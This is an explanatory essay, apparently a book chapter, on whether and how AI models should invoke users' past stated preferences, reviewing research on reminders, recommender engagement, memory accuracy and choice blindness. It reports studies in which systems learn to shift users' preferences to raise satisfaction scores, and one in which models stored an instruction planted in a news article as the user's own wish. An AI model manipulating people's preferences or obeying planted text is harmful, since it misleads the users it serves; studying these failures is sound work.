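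People found the chatbot more intelligent and engaging when it referred back to what they had said, whether it quoted or paraphrased. Exact quotations also raised privacy concerns, but Dana can check a quotation against her memory more easily than a paraphrase, which may contain the assistant's interpretation. A designer could reduce this conflict by giving the date and a link to the original conversation, or by paraphrasing first and letting her open the exact words.

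The experiment measured what people thought of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether being quoted made them uncomfortable about their habits or led them to floss more. Flossing is also less personal than a conflict between work and family.

Trials of coaching chatbots measure behaviour but don't isolate the effect of reminders. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone app that encourages physical activity. Its chatbot, Beebo, uses strategies from motivational interviewing, can refer to past conversations, and helps people plan their week. For four weeks, 54 people used either the full app or a version that had no language model but still let them set goals, track their activity and get notifications.

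Both groups became more active, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Those who had the chatbot spent more than five times as long in the app but were not clearly more active. They reported enjoying exercise more, believing more strongly that it was good for them, and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

The results suggest that a chatbot can talk to people about their goals without making them feel guilty. They don't show that guilt is unnecessary for changing behaviour, because the chatbot group did no better on activity than the other group. Jörke and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory and didn't design it to detect differences in activity. They suggest the change in attitudes might help people stay active for longer, but a four-week trial can't establish that.

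### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose researchers recruited freelancers who had once told an assistant that they wanted fewer weekend jobs, and waited until each asked for help accepting one. The researchers could then compare the effect of a true reminder of that statement with that of an irrelevant but equally uncomfortable reminder. Dana might see either her sentence from March or a reminder that she had promised to phone her sister more often and hadn't. The researchers would first test the messages on other people to make sure they were equally unpleasant.

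This comparison would show whether any bad feeling makes people turn work down. It wouldn't rule out dissonance, because dissonance theory predicts that people relieve a discomfort by dealing with the conflict that caused it. Guilt about her sister should make Dana pick up the phone, but it needn't affect her decision about the project.

The researchers would therefore also need to show people the relevant sentence while weakening the influence of the discomfort. Bran and Vaidis describe a method for this from dissonance research. In the original experiment, participants took a harmless pill that they believed would make them feel bad. They blamed the pill for their discomfort and no longer tried to resolve the inconsistency. Researchers studying an assistant could tell some people that a new screen layout makes users slightly tense, and explain the deception afterwards. In other studies,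 however, people have also attributed dissonance to pleasant things such as cartoons, which is puzzling if dissonance is an unpleasant feeling.

Another group could be people whose original reason no longer applies. Suppose Dana wanted free weekends to be with her daughter, but her daughter now plays football every weekend. The March sentence no longer gives Dana much reason to decline. A reminder that works by informing her should have little effect, but one that works by making her feel inconsistent might still change her mind.

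| What people see when they ask for the email | If reminders work by informing | If they work by dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| Their old statement | More decline than with no reminder | More decline than with no reminder |
| An equally uncomfortable reminder about something else | No change | No change, unless any bad mood is enough |
| Their old statement, with another explanation for feeling tense | As many decline as with the statement alone | Fewer decline than with the statement alone |
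| Their old statement, after the reason for it has gone | Little or no change | More still decline |

The experiment would need to be much larger than the one in the shower room. If a reminder had the same effect as the average question about intentions, 0.24 standard deviations, researchers would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To test whether blaming the screen layout removes the effect, they would need about twice as many in each group. They should also ask everyone a month later whether they were glad of their decision. If people who had declined only to escape the discomfort regretted it more than people who had remembered a good reason, companies would have a practical motive to care about the difference.

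## Do stated preferences guide better than behaviour?

An assistant could ignore what Dana said in March and look at what she does. If she accepted nine weekend jobs last year and turned down three, her behaviour suggests that she likes weekend work. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices seem to show they want. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because statements may not predict what people do and people sometimes say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

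The case for reminding Dana is much stronger if her words contain information that her behaviour doesn't. Recommender systems provide some of the best evidence on this, because most of them rely on behaviour.

### How a feed ranks what it shows

A social media recommender system collects posts a user might see, predicts how the user will respond to each, scores each post from those predictions and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

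A very simple system might rank posts by P(like) + 10 × P(reply), where P is a predicted probability. Suppose a friend's holiday photos have a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. An infuriating political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05. The political post goes first, even if the user would reply only out of annoyance and would rather not have seen it.

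The formula treats a reply as a sign that the user wanted the post. Companies rely on such signs partly because they have so many of them. For *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personalised AI, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used more than a million records of activity on Meta's platforms. Only about 5% were deliberate signals such as likes, comments and saves, and even a like is weak evidence of what someone wants from their feed in general. Nearly 64% of the records were skips. People may skip something because they dislike it, or because they are busy or distracted, so Jiang and colleagues drew no conclusion from a skip on its own.

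Platforms ask people direct questions, such as how interested they are in a post, and many use the answers in ranking. But answers are much rarer than clicks, so behaviour has far more influence on what people see.

### Two systems in one user

A party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by how much the guest has eaten will refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how a platform could make its users worse off even if its only goal were their happiness.

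In their model, two systems share control of one user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one, and if it doesn't, system 2 can decide to leave. The model has four parameters:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
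- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and keeps the user there. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. After that, the user has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. The expected totals are therefore:

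- items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net value to the user = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away altogether.

Suppose Dana watches short videos in the evening, with *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. She would like to watch five on average, and the platform can change only how much watching one makes her want to watch another.

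| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net value to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0, because a visit would be worth 5 − 9 = −4 |

When *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, Dana watches 80% more and loses 80% of the benefit. The platform would see the same nine videos if it had instead found material that held her reflective interest for longer (*q* = 8/9 and *p* = 0), but then her net value would be 9. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which of these has happened, and it might be baffled when she deletes her account after months of watching more and more.

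Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If the value of each video also rose with its moreishness, so that *v̄* = 2 + 0.8*p*, Dana would do best at *p* = 0.5, with a net value of 6. As *p* rose further, she would keep watching more, but her net value would fall.

A well-meaning outsider has the same problem as the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in meant to help users would also end up promoting whatever engaged them most if it could learn only from their activity. Similarly, an assistant that knew only about Dana's nine weekend jobs couldn't tell whether she had taken them gladly or had found it hard to say no.

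The model shows clearly that behaviour can mislead, but it doesn't show that reflection is right. It assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, but Schelling recognised that the self that makes the plans isn't always the one to support. Some of what people say also doesn't come from system 2, and Dana's sentence from March may not have.

### Films people meant to watch

People who rented films by post chose them days or weeks before watching them, so rental records show both what people planned and what they did. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, who rented 101,545 DVDs over four months in 2006. Each customer kept a ranked list of films and could have three at home at a time, with no late fees. When a customer returned one, the company posted the next available film on the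 list.

The researchers wanted to know whether customers put off films they thought they should watch in favour of films they wanted to watch. They had volunteers rate 500 films on both counts, then used details such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. *Kokoda Front Line*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, ranked as the strongest "should" film, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" end.

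As the researchers expected, customers kept "should" films longer. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep the documentary about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of 17%. They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had received one after the other. Customers returned the later film before the earlier one in 13.3% of the pairs where the earlier film was more of a "should" film, compared with 11.3% of the pairs where it was less of one.

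The difference is small. Even when the more worthy film came first, customers returned the two in the planned order about 87% of the time. The figures probably understate the effect, because some people had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so couldn't change the order. Still, most of these customers' plans were a fairly good guide to what they did.

It is also unclear why people put the documentaries off. They might have given in to something more fun, or sensibly saved a serious film for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had ever put off a film in this way. About 65% said the other film was more appealing at the time, and 31% said they were waiting for the right mood. As Quickflix customers gained experience, they also delayed "should" films less, but did not rent fewer of them. The researchers see this as evidence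 that people were learning to control a bad habit, since they would have no reason to give up a sensible one. That is plausible, but experienced customers may also have become better at choosing documentaries they would enjoy.

A recommender trained on which films people watched soonest would recommend slightly more action films than one trained on their lists. The study can't show which recommender would have made customers happier, because nobody asked them how they felt about the films afterwards. Likewise, a gap between Dana's plan and her choice is a reason to look more closely, but it alone doesn't show that the plan was better.

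### Ranking a feed by what people say

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users what they thought of the tweets its algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

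Twitter users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall than the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and left people feeling worse about that side (0.17). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Judging only by time spent, the company would have missed that people didn't want the political tweets it was choosing.

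The researchers then built a different feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's selection, and they contained less hostility between political groups.

However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. So people who get the feed they ask for might hear less from those who disagree with them. The researchers reduced this problem by putting the less hostile tweet first when someone liked two tweets equally. That version cut hostility towards both groups without showing people more tweets from their own side,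 but it added a goal that users hadn't stated.

Nobody used the new feed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked roughly half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study is good evidence that asking people reveals something that engagement doesn't, but it can't show how they would feel after a month with a feed based on their answers.

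More importantly for Dana, the participants were giving their views on specific tweets they had just read, while her March statement was six months old by September and was about weekend work in general. To test statements like hers, researchers would have to ask people in March what they wanted from their feeds, use those answers to rank posts in September, and then ask whether they were satisfied. The closest equivalent to the Twitter survey would be to ask Dana what she thinks of this particular project, and her request for an acceptance email is already a recent statement about it. Evidence that people's statements can be a better guide than their clicks is therefore no reason to prefer her old statement to her new one.

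### Asking for a different feed

People may also want to change what appeals to them. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip might truthfully say they want more of it and still wish they didn't. Frankfurt would call that wish a second-order desire. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) discuss how anyone could design for such desires in a fictional dialogue, *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* They reject engagement as a measure of people's true needs, but warn that "true preferences" are hard to define too, because what people prefer changes with the situation and over time.

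Their warning applies to an app that asks users who they want to become and then ranks everything accordingly, a simple design that many people might find attractive. A user asked on New Year's Day might choose lectures and exercise videos, but by mid-February they might want a comedy after work. The app would need some way to tell whether the comedy was a lapse, a rest or a change of mind, since neither the January answer nor the February click shows which.

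Large platforms have recently begun to let people describe what they want in words, though mostly for more modest purposes. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based app, introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people publicly ask for more or less of a topic. A private version, "Your Algo", followed in June, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026). The same month, Instagram extended its "Your Algorithm" tool to the main feed. The tool lets people choose topics, starting from what they have done in the app, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook users have been able to add or remove interests through a chatbot since October. *Fans Now Control Their Feeds* (Houghton, 2026) describes a similar shift at TikTok and YouTube.

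Threads users can request changes to their feed that last one, three or seven days, according to Сизов (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*. The time limit keeps a passing wish from shaping someone's feed for years. It is less useful to a person who wants a lasting change, because they have to renew the request every week, even when they are tempted not to. A request that lasts longer, or a phone limit that takes a day to loosen, would suit them better.

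These tools give platforms more statements to work with, but engagement may still be the goal. Ammon News notes that the tools are also a way for companies to increase it. Someone who asks for more about baseball may get the baseball posts that will keep them scrolling longest. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, writes that Instagram's later tests still left out some of the changes users most wanted. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people with older controls also struggled to get recommendations that matched what they said they wanted.

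### When the system can change what people want

Besides the difficulty of finding out what people want, there is the problem that a system they use every day may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces this problem with a case much like Dana's. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

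Suppose the company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's satisfaction over time. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health produces higher ratings than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each action. In the extended model, the person also has a cognitive state *θ*, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ*, and a different *θ* means a different reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>. The designer then has to choose whose scores to add up. Two of the possibilities are:

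- initial preferences: add up *R*<sub>*θ*₀</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>) over all steps *t*, scoring every action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> by what the person wanted at the start
- current preferences: add up *R*<sub>*θ*ₜ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>), scoring each action by what the person wants when it happens

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea and would score it at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who scores each further one at +100. The table adds up the scores if the system shows him one at each of three steps. Leaving him alone would score 0.

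| Step | By Bob's initial preferences | By his preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | −100 | +100 |
| 3 | −100 | +100 |
| Total | −300 | +100 |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone, but one that serves his current preferences will convert him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection over three or more steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time have essentially the same aim as the second system.

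A system that always keeps to what people wanted first can also serve them badly. If Bob already believes the theories when he starts using the system, his initial preferences favour showing him more. If he later begins to doubt them, the system will try to restore his belief. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because by then he may be repeating what the system has taught him. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, with a score of −10 for every step he spent wishing he had done something else.

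An assistant that served Dana's initial preferences would be doing what Lang calls dropping anchor. One trying to maximise her satisfaction over the coming year might learn to talk her out of caring about free weekends, if that made her easier to please. That risk is a serious objection to training an assistant for long-run satisfaction, but a much weaker one to the view that Dana's present choice decides, because on that view the assistant only has to write the email she wants and doesn't have to plan how to make her want emails that are easier to write.

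A system that looked only one step ahead would have less incentive to change people, but it would still have some. It would keep choosing clickbait, which works immediately and damages users' trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims, and each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. The most careful one allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, which would rule out any action in Bob's case.

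The numbers alone can't show whether a change is bad. The same table could describe a good education if it showed Bob coming to like classical music, which he disliked until he heard some, rather than conspiracy theories. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to judge how good the new preference is or how Bob came to have it, and people will disagree about both. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

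### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that a system people use for long enough will influence what they want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They also divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments that form part of someone's identity, and general values. One of their examples is a person who earns money to support a family but works so much that family life suffers. Dana may be in the same position if she wants both the fee and the weekend for her daughter's sake.

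They propose that a system should try to improve a person's wellbeing within five limits:

- Coherence: it shouldn't add to conflict between the layers of what someone wants.
- Endorsement: the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- Bounded influence: it shouldn't change their preferences too much or too quickly.
- Accuracy: it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
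- Options: the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their choices open.

These limits work better than choosing between initial and current preferences, because they let Dana change her mind while restricting how far the assistant may push her. The limit on influence, which is the most precise, caps the difference between a person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as having no system. Suppose Dana's concern for free weekends was 8 out of 10 in March and fell to 4 by September with the assistant, but would have fallen only to 7 without it. The assistant's influence in September is then 3 points, because her concern would have fallen by the other point anyway.

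That calculation depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a good friend who would have kept Dana's concern at 8, the assistant's influence is 4 points. Kanwal and Tran leave open which baseline to use, how to measure the layers, and how much influence to allow. Nobody can observe what Dana would have wanted without the assistant. A company could estimate the average effect by comparing users with and without the feature, but an average might hide large effects on a few people.

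The limit on endorsement can fail in the way Alice's case showed, because someone whose preferences the system has changed may approve of the change. The limit on influence should catch this, but only as well as the company can measure influence. It would still be worth asking Dana next spring whether she is glad she took the project, as long as the assistant hadn't told her all winter that she should be glad.

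The advice to keep options open is easier to follow, because it doesn't require anyone to know what Dana really wants. She can accept one project and still turn down the next. But if she is about to promise a client every weekend for two years, a mistake would do her far more harm, and the assistant has a much better reason to mention what she said in March.

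## How reliable is the record of what someone said?

Any reminder of what Dana said in March depends on a note in the assistant's memory. The reminder is sound only if she said what the note attributes to her, the note fairly represents what she has said about weekend work, and she still wants the same thing. The assistant can be wrong about any of these without Dana noticing.

### What ChatGPT writes down

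Some of the best evidence on what assistants store comes from people who used European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 of these people and found 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory.

Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share in a larger set, where direct commands from users led to 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. If Dana's March sentence is in the assistant's memory, the software probably saved it because it classed the sentence as useful, and she may not know it is there.

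About 52% of the entries in the first study contained psychological information, such as a person's desires, emotions or beliefs. ChatGPT may not have inferred all of it, since someone who types "I want to change careers" has stated a desire outright. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries, so a note like Dana's is typical of what ChatGPT keeps.

To find out how faithful the entries were, Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the user's history. Two researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

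| How well the history supported the entry | Share of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user preparing for a job interview asks for help with questions, and the entry says they are preparing for the interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | A user asks for cheap meals that give more energy, and the entry says he wants to improve his energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | A user asks for bands like Nirvana, and the entry says "User likes Nirvana" |
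| Unsupported | 4% | A user asks for a cover letter, and the entry gives a name that appears nowhere in the message |

If Dana's assistant had 30 notes about her and made mistakes at the same rate, about 23 would report what she said, four would be reasonable inferences and three would have little or no support. Some of those three might still be true. The name in the last example, for instance, probably came from a file the user had uploaded, which the judging model couldn't see.

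The ratings could also be too high, because the model counted earlier memory entries as part of the history. If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded in April that Dana never works weekends, an entry repeating this in May would look well supported. The effect is probably small, since the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the full history and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

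More importantly, the study covered only individual saved entries. ChatGPT now also compiles summaries from many past chats, which leaves more room for interpretation.

### When "you said" is false

An entry such as "User likes Nirvana" does little harm if the assistant uses it to suggest music. Telling the user, "You said you like Nirvana", would be worse, because the user never said that. That statement would be false even if the user had loved the band for years.

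Dana can check a quotation against the original conversation, but an inference about her may be wrong even if every message behind it is real. If the assistant infers from her late-night messages that she wants less work and writes "It looks as though you'd like fewer weekend jobs", she can ask why, and the assistant has to defend its claim. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, the claim belongs in the assistant's commitment store.

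"You said you wanted fewer weekend jobs" attributes the claim to Dana instead. She then has to take back something she never said, and if she wants the project, she appears to contradict herself. Any discomfort she feels about the inconsistency would come from a commitment the software invented.

The record may even contain someone else's words. In an experiment from *Remembered as Brief* (2026), AI models summarised a local news article containing one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's own preference every time. GLM, another Chinese model, did so 65% of the time when the line was in an article and 36% of the time when it was in a search result. If Dana asked for a summary of an article about burnout, the article's publisher could plant a wish in her record the same way. A note should therefore include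 both the words and who wrote them.

### A fair sample of what she thinks

Even a perfect transcript covers only what people happened to type or click. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The reader's feed may keep showing content about the illness after the friend gets good news.

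People's messages to an assistant may be lopsided too, since they often write to it when they have a problem. Dana might have enjoyed seven of the nine weekend jobs she took last year and mentioned only the two that went badly. A search of her messages would then find only two complaints. Quoting both instead of one would make the evidence look stronger without making it more representative.

One safeguard is to require a lot of evidence before treating something as a lasting preference. Jiang and colleagues did this when they built the simulated users for PersonaMem-v3, their test of personalised AI. They gave a possible preference one point for each deliberate action that supported it, such as a like, and half a point for each indirect sign, such as watching most of a video. A long-term preference needed 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 from indirect signs. A short-term interest,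 such as planning a trip, needed only three points and could expire when the trip was over.

Those thresholds suit social media, where the average user in the data had more than 4,000 recorded events in a month. Dana's one sentence is far fewer than 20 data points, but a clear sentence can reveal more than 20 likes do, so it shouldn't be ignored just because she said it once. The distinction between lasting and temporary preferences does apply to her, though. If all her clients had deadlines in March, her sentence may have been about that month.

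### Has she changed since March?

People rarely tell an assistant each time their preferences change, but they do mention events such as a new job or a move, from which a friend would infer some of the changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do the same. One of its simulated users likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with questions. After becoming a chief executive, she starts to prefer direct advice but never says that her preference has changed. If a model replies with questions when she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, it is using a preference she stated earlier but no longer holds.

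The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. A model chooses among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. If models made mistakes at random, they would pick that reply in a quarter of their wrong answers. All 25 models picked it more often, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

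These scores don't measure how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. Newer models have also replaced the best model tested. Still, the preference for outdated replies remained when the researchers filtered the questions less strictly.

Two of the newest models tested did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, so finding the right conversation wasn't their only difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. An assistant is therefore much more dependable if Dana tells it that she has changed her mind than if she leaves it to work this out.

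A December 2026 paper reportedly found an even wider gap. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article written by an AI model, nine models were almost always right when users stated a change outright. When an event only implied the change, the models scored between 2.2% and 13.3%, while people scored 93.3%. Presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised the models' accuracy by 52 points, but they then began to override preferences users had stated explicitly. Barlark's account is secondhand, and the site warns that it may contain mistakes, so its figures are less reliable than HorizonBench's.

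If the account is right, training an assistant to notice changes could replace one mistake with another. Suppose Dana mentions in August that her daughter has joined a football team that plays every weekend. The assistant might conclude that Dana no longer needs her weekends free, when she wants them free to watch the matches.

Human data from HorizonBench also suggest caution about such conclusions. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may have occurred only because people answer differently on different days.

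At that rate, if Dana had four experiences between March and September that might affect how she feels about weekends, and their effects were independent, the chance that at least one had shifted several related preferences would be about 54% (1 − 0.825⁴). But any single experience would probably have left her preferences much as they were. A test's designers know which events changed their simulated users because they wrote the changes in. Dana's assistant knows only that her daughter plays football, which is a reason to doubt the March note but not to replace it with a guess.

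People seem to want an assistant to take account of such doubts. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people preferred different kinds of reply depending on how reliable a stored preference was, while most models applied the preference regardless. Models could usually pick a suitable reply from a list, but they were much worse at writing one, especially when the preference was uncertain or the user had revised it.

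### Better notes

A better-designed memory could make some of these problems visible. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe a system whose notes each contain a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and its status. A claim is "active" if it still holds, "superseded" if a later preference has replaced it, and "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. An order for oat milk can apply to one delivery only, so it doesn't affect every later order. A note about Dana might look like this:

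> Wants to stop taking weekend work | evidence: her message of 8 March | scope: paid freelance jobs | status: superseded on 14 June

Many existing systems overwrite or delete old notes, so the record no longer shows whether someone has outgrown a wish or would rather not discuss it. Lu and colleagues' system keeps that distinction and did better than other memory systems on two tests of personalised assistance.

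However, the language model that fills in the labels can get them wrong. Lu and colleagues checked the format of the notes in their training examples, but not whether the notes were true. The system also can't always process a user's whole history. In one of the two tests, it kept the beginning of each history, so it could have missed a change of mind near the end. If Dana's wish were labeled "active," that would then mean only that the software found no withdrawal in the part it processed.

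### Would Dana notice a mistake?

Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness suggest that people often accept a false record of their own opinions. Errors in a company's record may therefore matter even if users can correct them. Dana should know better than anyone what she said, but she might still accept a mistaken record of it.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a paper survey about moral questions, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When participants went through the survey with the researchers moments later, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

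The effect also appeared with political opinions during a Swedish general election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people about issues that divided the two main coalitions, then secretly changed their answers to match the opposing coalition. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and some participants' voting intentions shifted afterwards.

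A false record can also affect what people later remember. In an experiment reported in *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers later asked participants who had accepted altered answers to recall their original ones. Participants remembered something closer to the altered version for 68% of these answers, but misremembered only 19% of unaltered answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people probably accept changes most readily where their memory or opinion is already weak. But weak memory alone should produce mistakes in both directions, and participants misremembered only 2% of the accepted answers in any other way.

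Researchers agree less about whether altered answers change what people want. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the political experiment in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims only that it did so "at least momentarily". The researchers think people treat their recorded answers as evidence of what they believe, and then come up with reasons for those answers.

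None of these experiments used an assistant's notes. Dana may have thought about her weekends more carefully than most people think about a survey question, so she would probably object if the assistant told her that she loved working on Sundays. But the participants were looking at answers they had given shortly before, whereas her sentence is six months old. She could easily miss a small change, such as "You decided to stop taking weekend work", which would turn her wish into a resolution with a much stronger claim on her.

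Showing Dana a summary and asking "Is this right?" is therefore a weak check. If she says yes, she may be remembering what she said in March or just accepting what is on the screen. The assistant should show her the original words before any interpretation, or ask how she feels about weekend work before showing her the note.

### What a fair reminder shows

Suppose Dana wrote her March sentence after working all weekend, and that she returned to the subject in June. The assistant could put this above the finished email:

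> On Sunday 8 March you wrote, "I want to stop taking weekend work." You had worked both days that weekend. On 14 June you wrote, "One weekend a month would be fine."
>
> Open these chats · I've changed my mind · That isn't what I meant · Don't bring this up again

The exact words let Dana see that she expressed a wish and didn't make a decision. She can use the date to estimate how much could have changed since then. The sentence about her weekend helps her judge whether she was describing her life in general or just a bad few days, but the assistant wrote that sentence, so she needs the link to check it.

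The June remark has to appear beside the March one. If it were only behind the link, most people would never see it, and the reminder would be quoting Dana selectively. The assistant doesn't have to list everything Dana has said about work, but it should include anything that would change how a reasonable person reads the sentence it quotes. It should also say if it has searched only some of her chats.

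Once the assistant has found the June remark, it may have nothing to remind Dana of. If she has taken no other weekend job in September, the project fits what she said most recently, and the assistant can just write the email.

Of the last three options, "I've changed my mind" marks the old note as outdated, "That isn't what I meant" corrects or deletes it, and "Don't bring this up again" stops the assistant from using the note, even though it may still be true.

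A correction also has to reach anything the software derived from the original note. Dash and colleagues found that the wording of a new ChatGPT entry overlapped more with a user's history when they counted entries from earlier conversations as part of that history, which suggests that old entries influence new ones. Deleting "Dana doesn't work weekends" would achieve little if a later summary still described her as someone who protects her free time. A company can't easily correct a copy that she has moved to another assistant, so the copy should include the note's date and original wording.

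If Dana deleted the March chat but the note survived, neither she nor the assistant can check what she wrote, so the assistant shouldn't tell her "you said". It could say that it has an old note about weekend work but no longer has the conversation behind it. However, a note that nobody can check is a poor reason to interrupt her, and deleting it would usually be better.

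## What happens when assistants set the past against a present request

Even if the note about Dana is accurate and she never took her wish back, the assistant has to decide whether to write the acceptance email she asks for. Wei Yang, of the China Europe International Business School, studied this kind of conflict in *When History Overrides Intent*, first in users' complaints, then in six AI models, and finally in an experiment with 360 people.

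Yang looked for cases in which an assistant's picture of a user overrides the user's current request without the user's authorisation. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in", after the psychological term for the expectations people form about someone they deal with often. It is roughly the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user currently says. A locked-in assistant gives too much weight to what it concluded about Dana in March when she asks for something different in September.

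### A "final attempt" and a coding lesson

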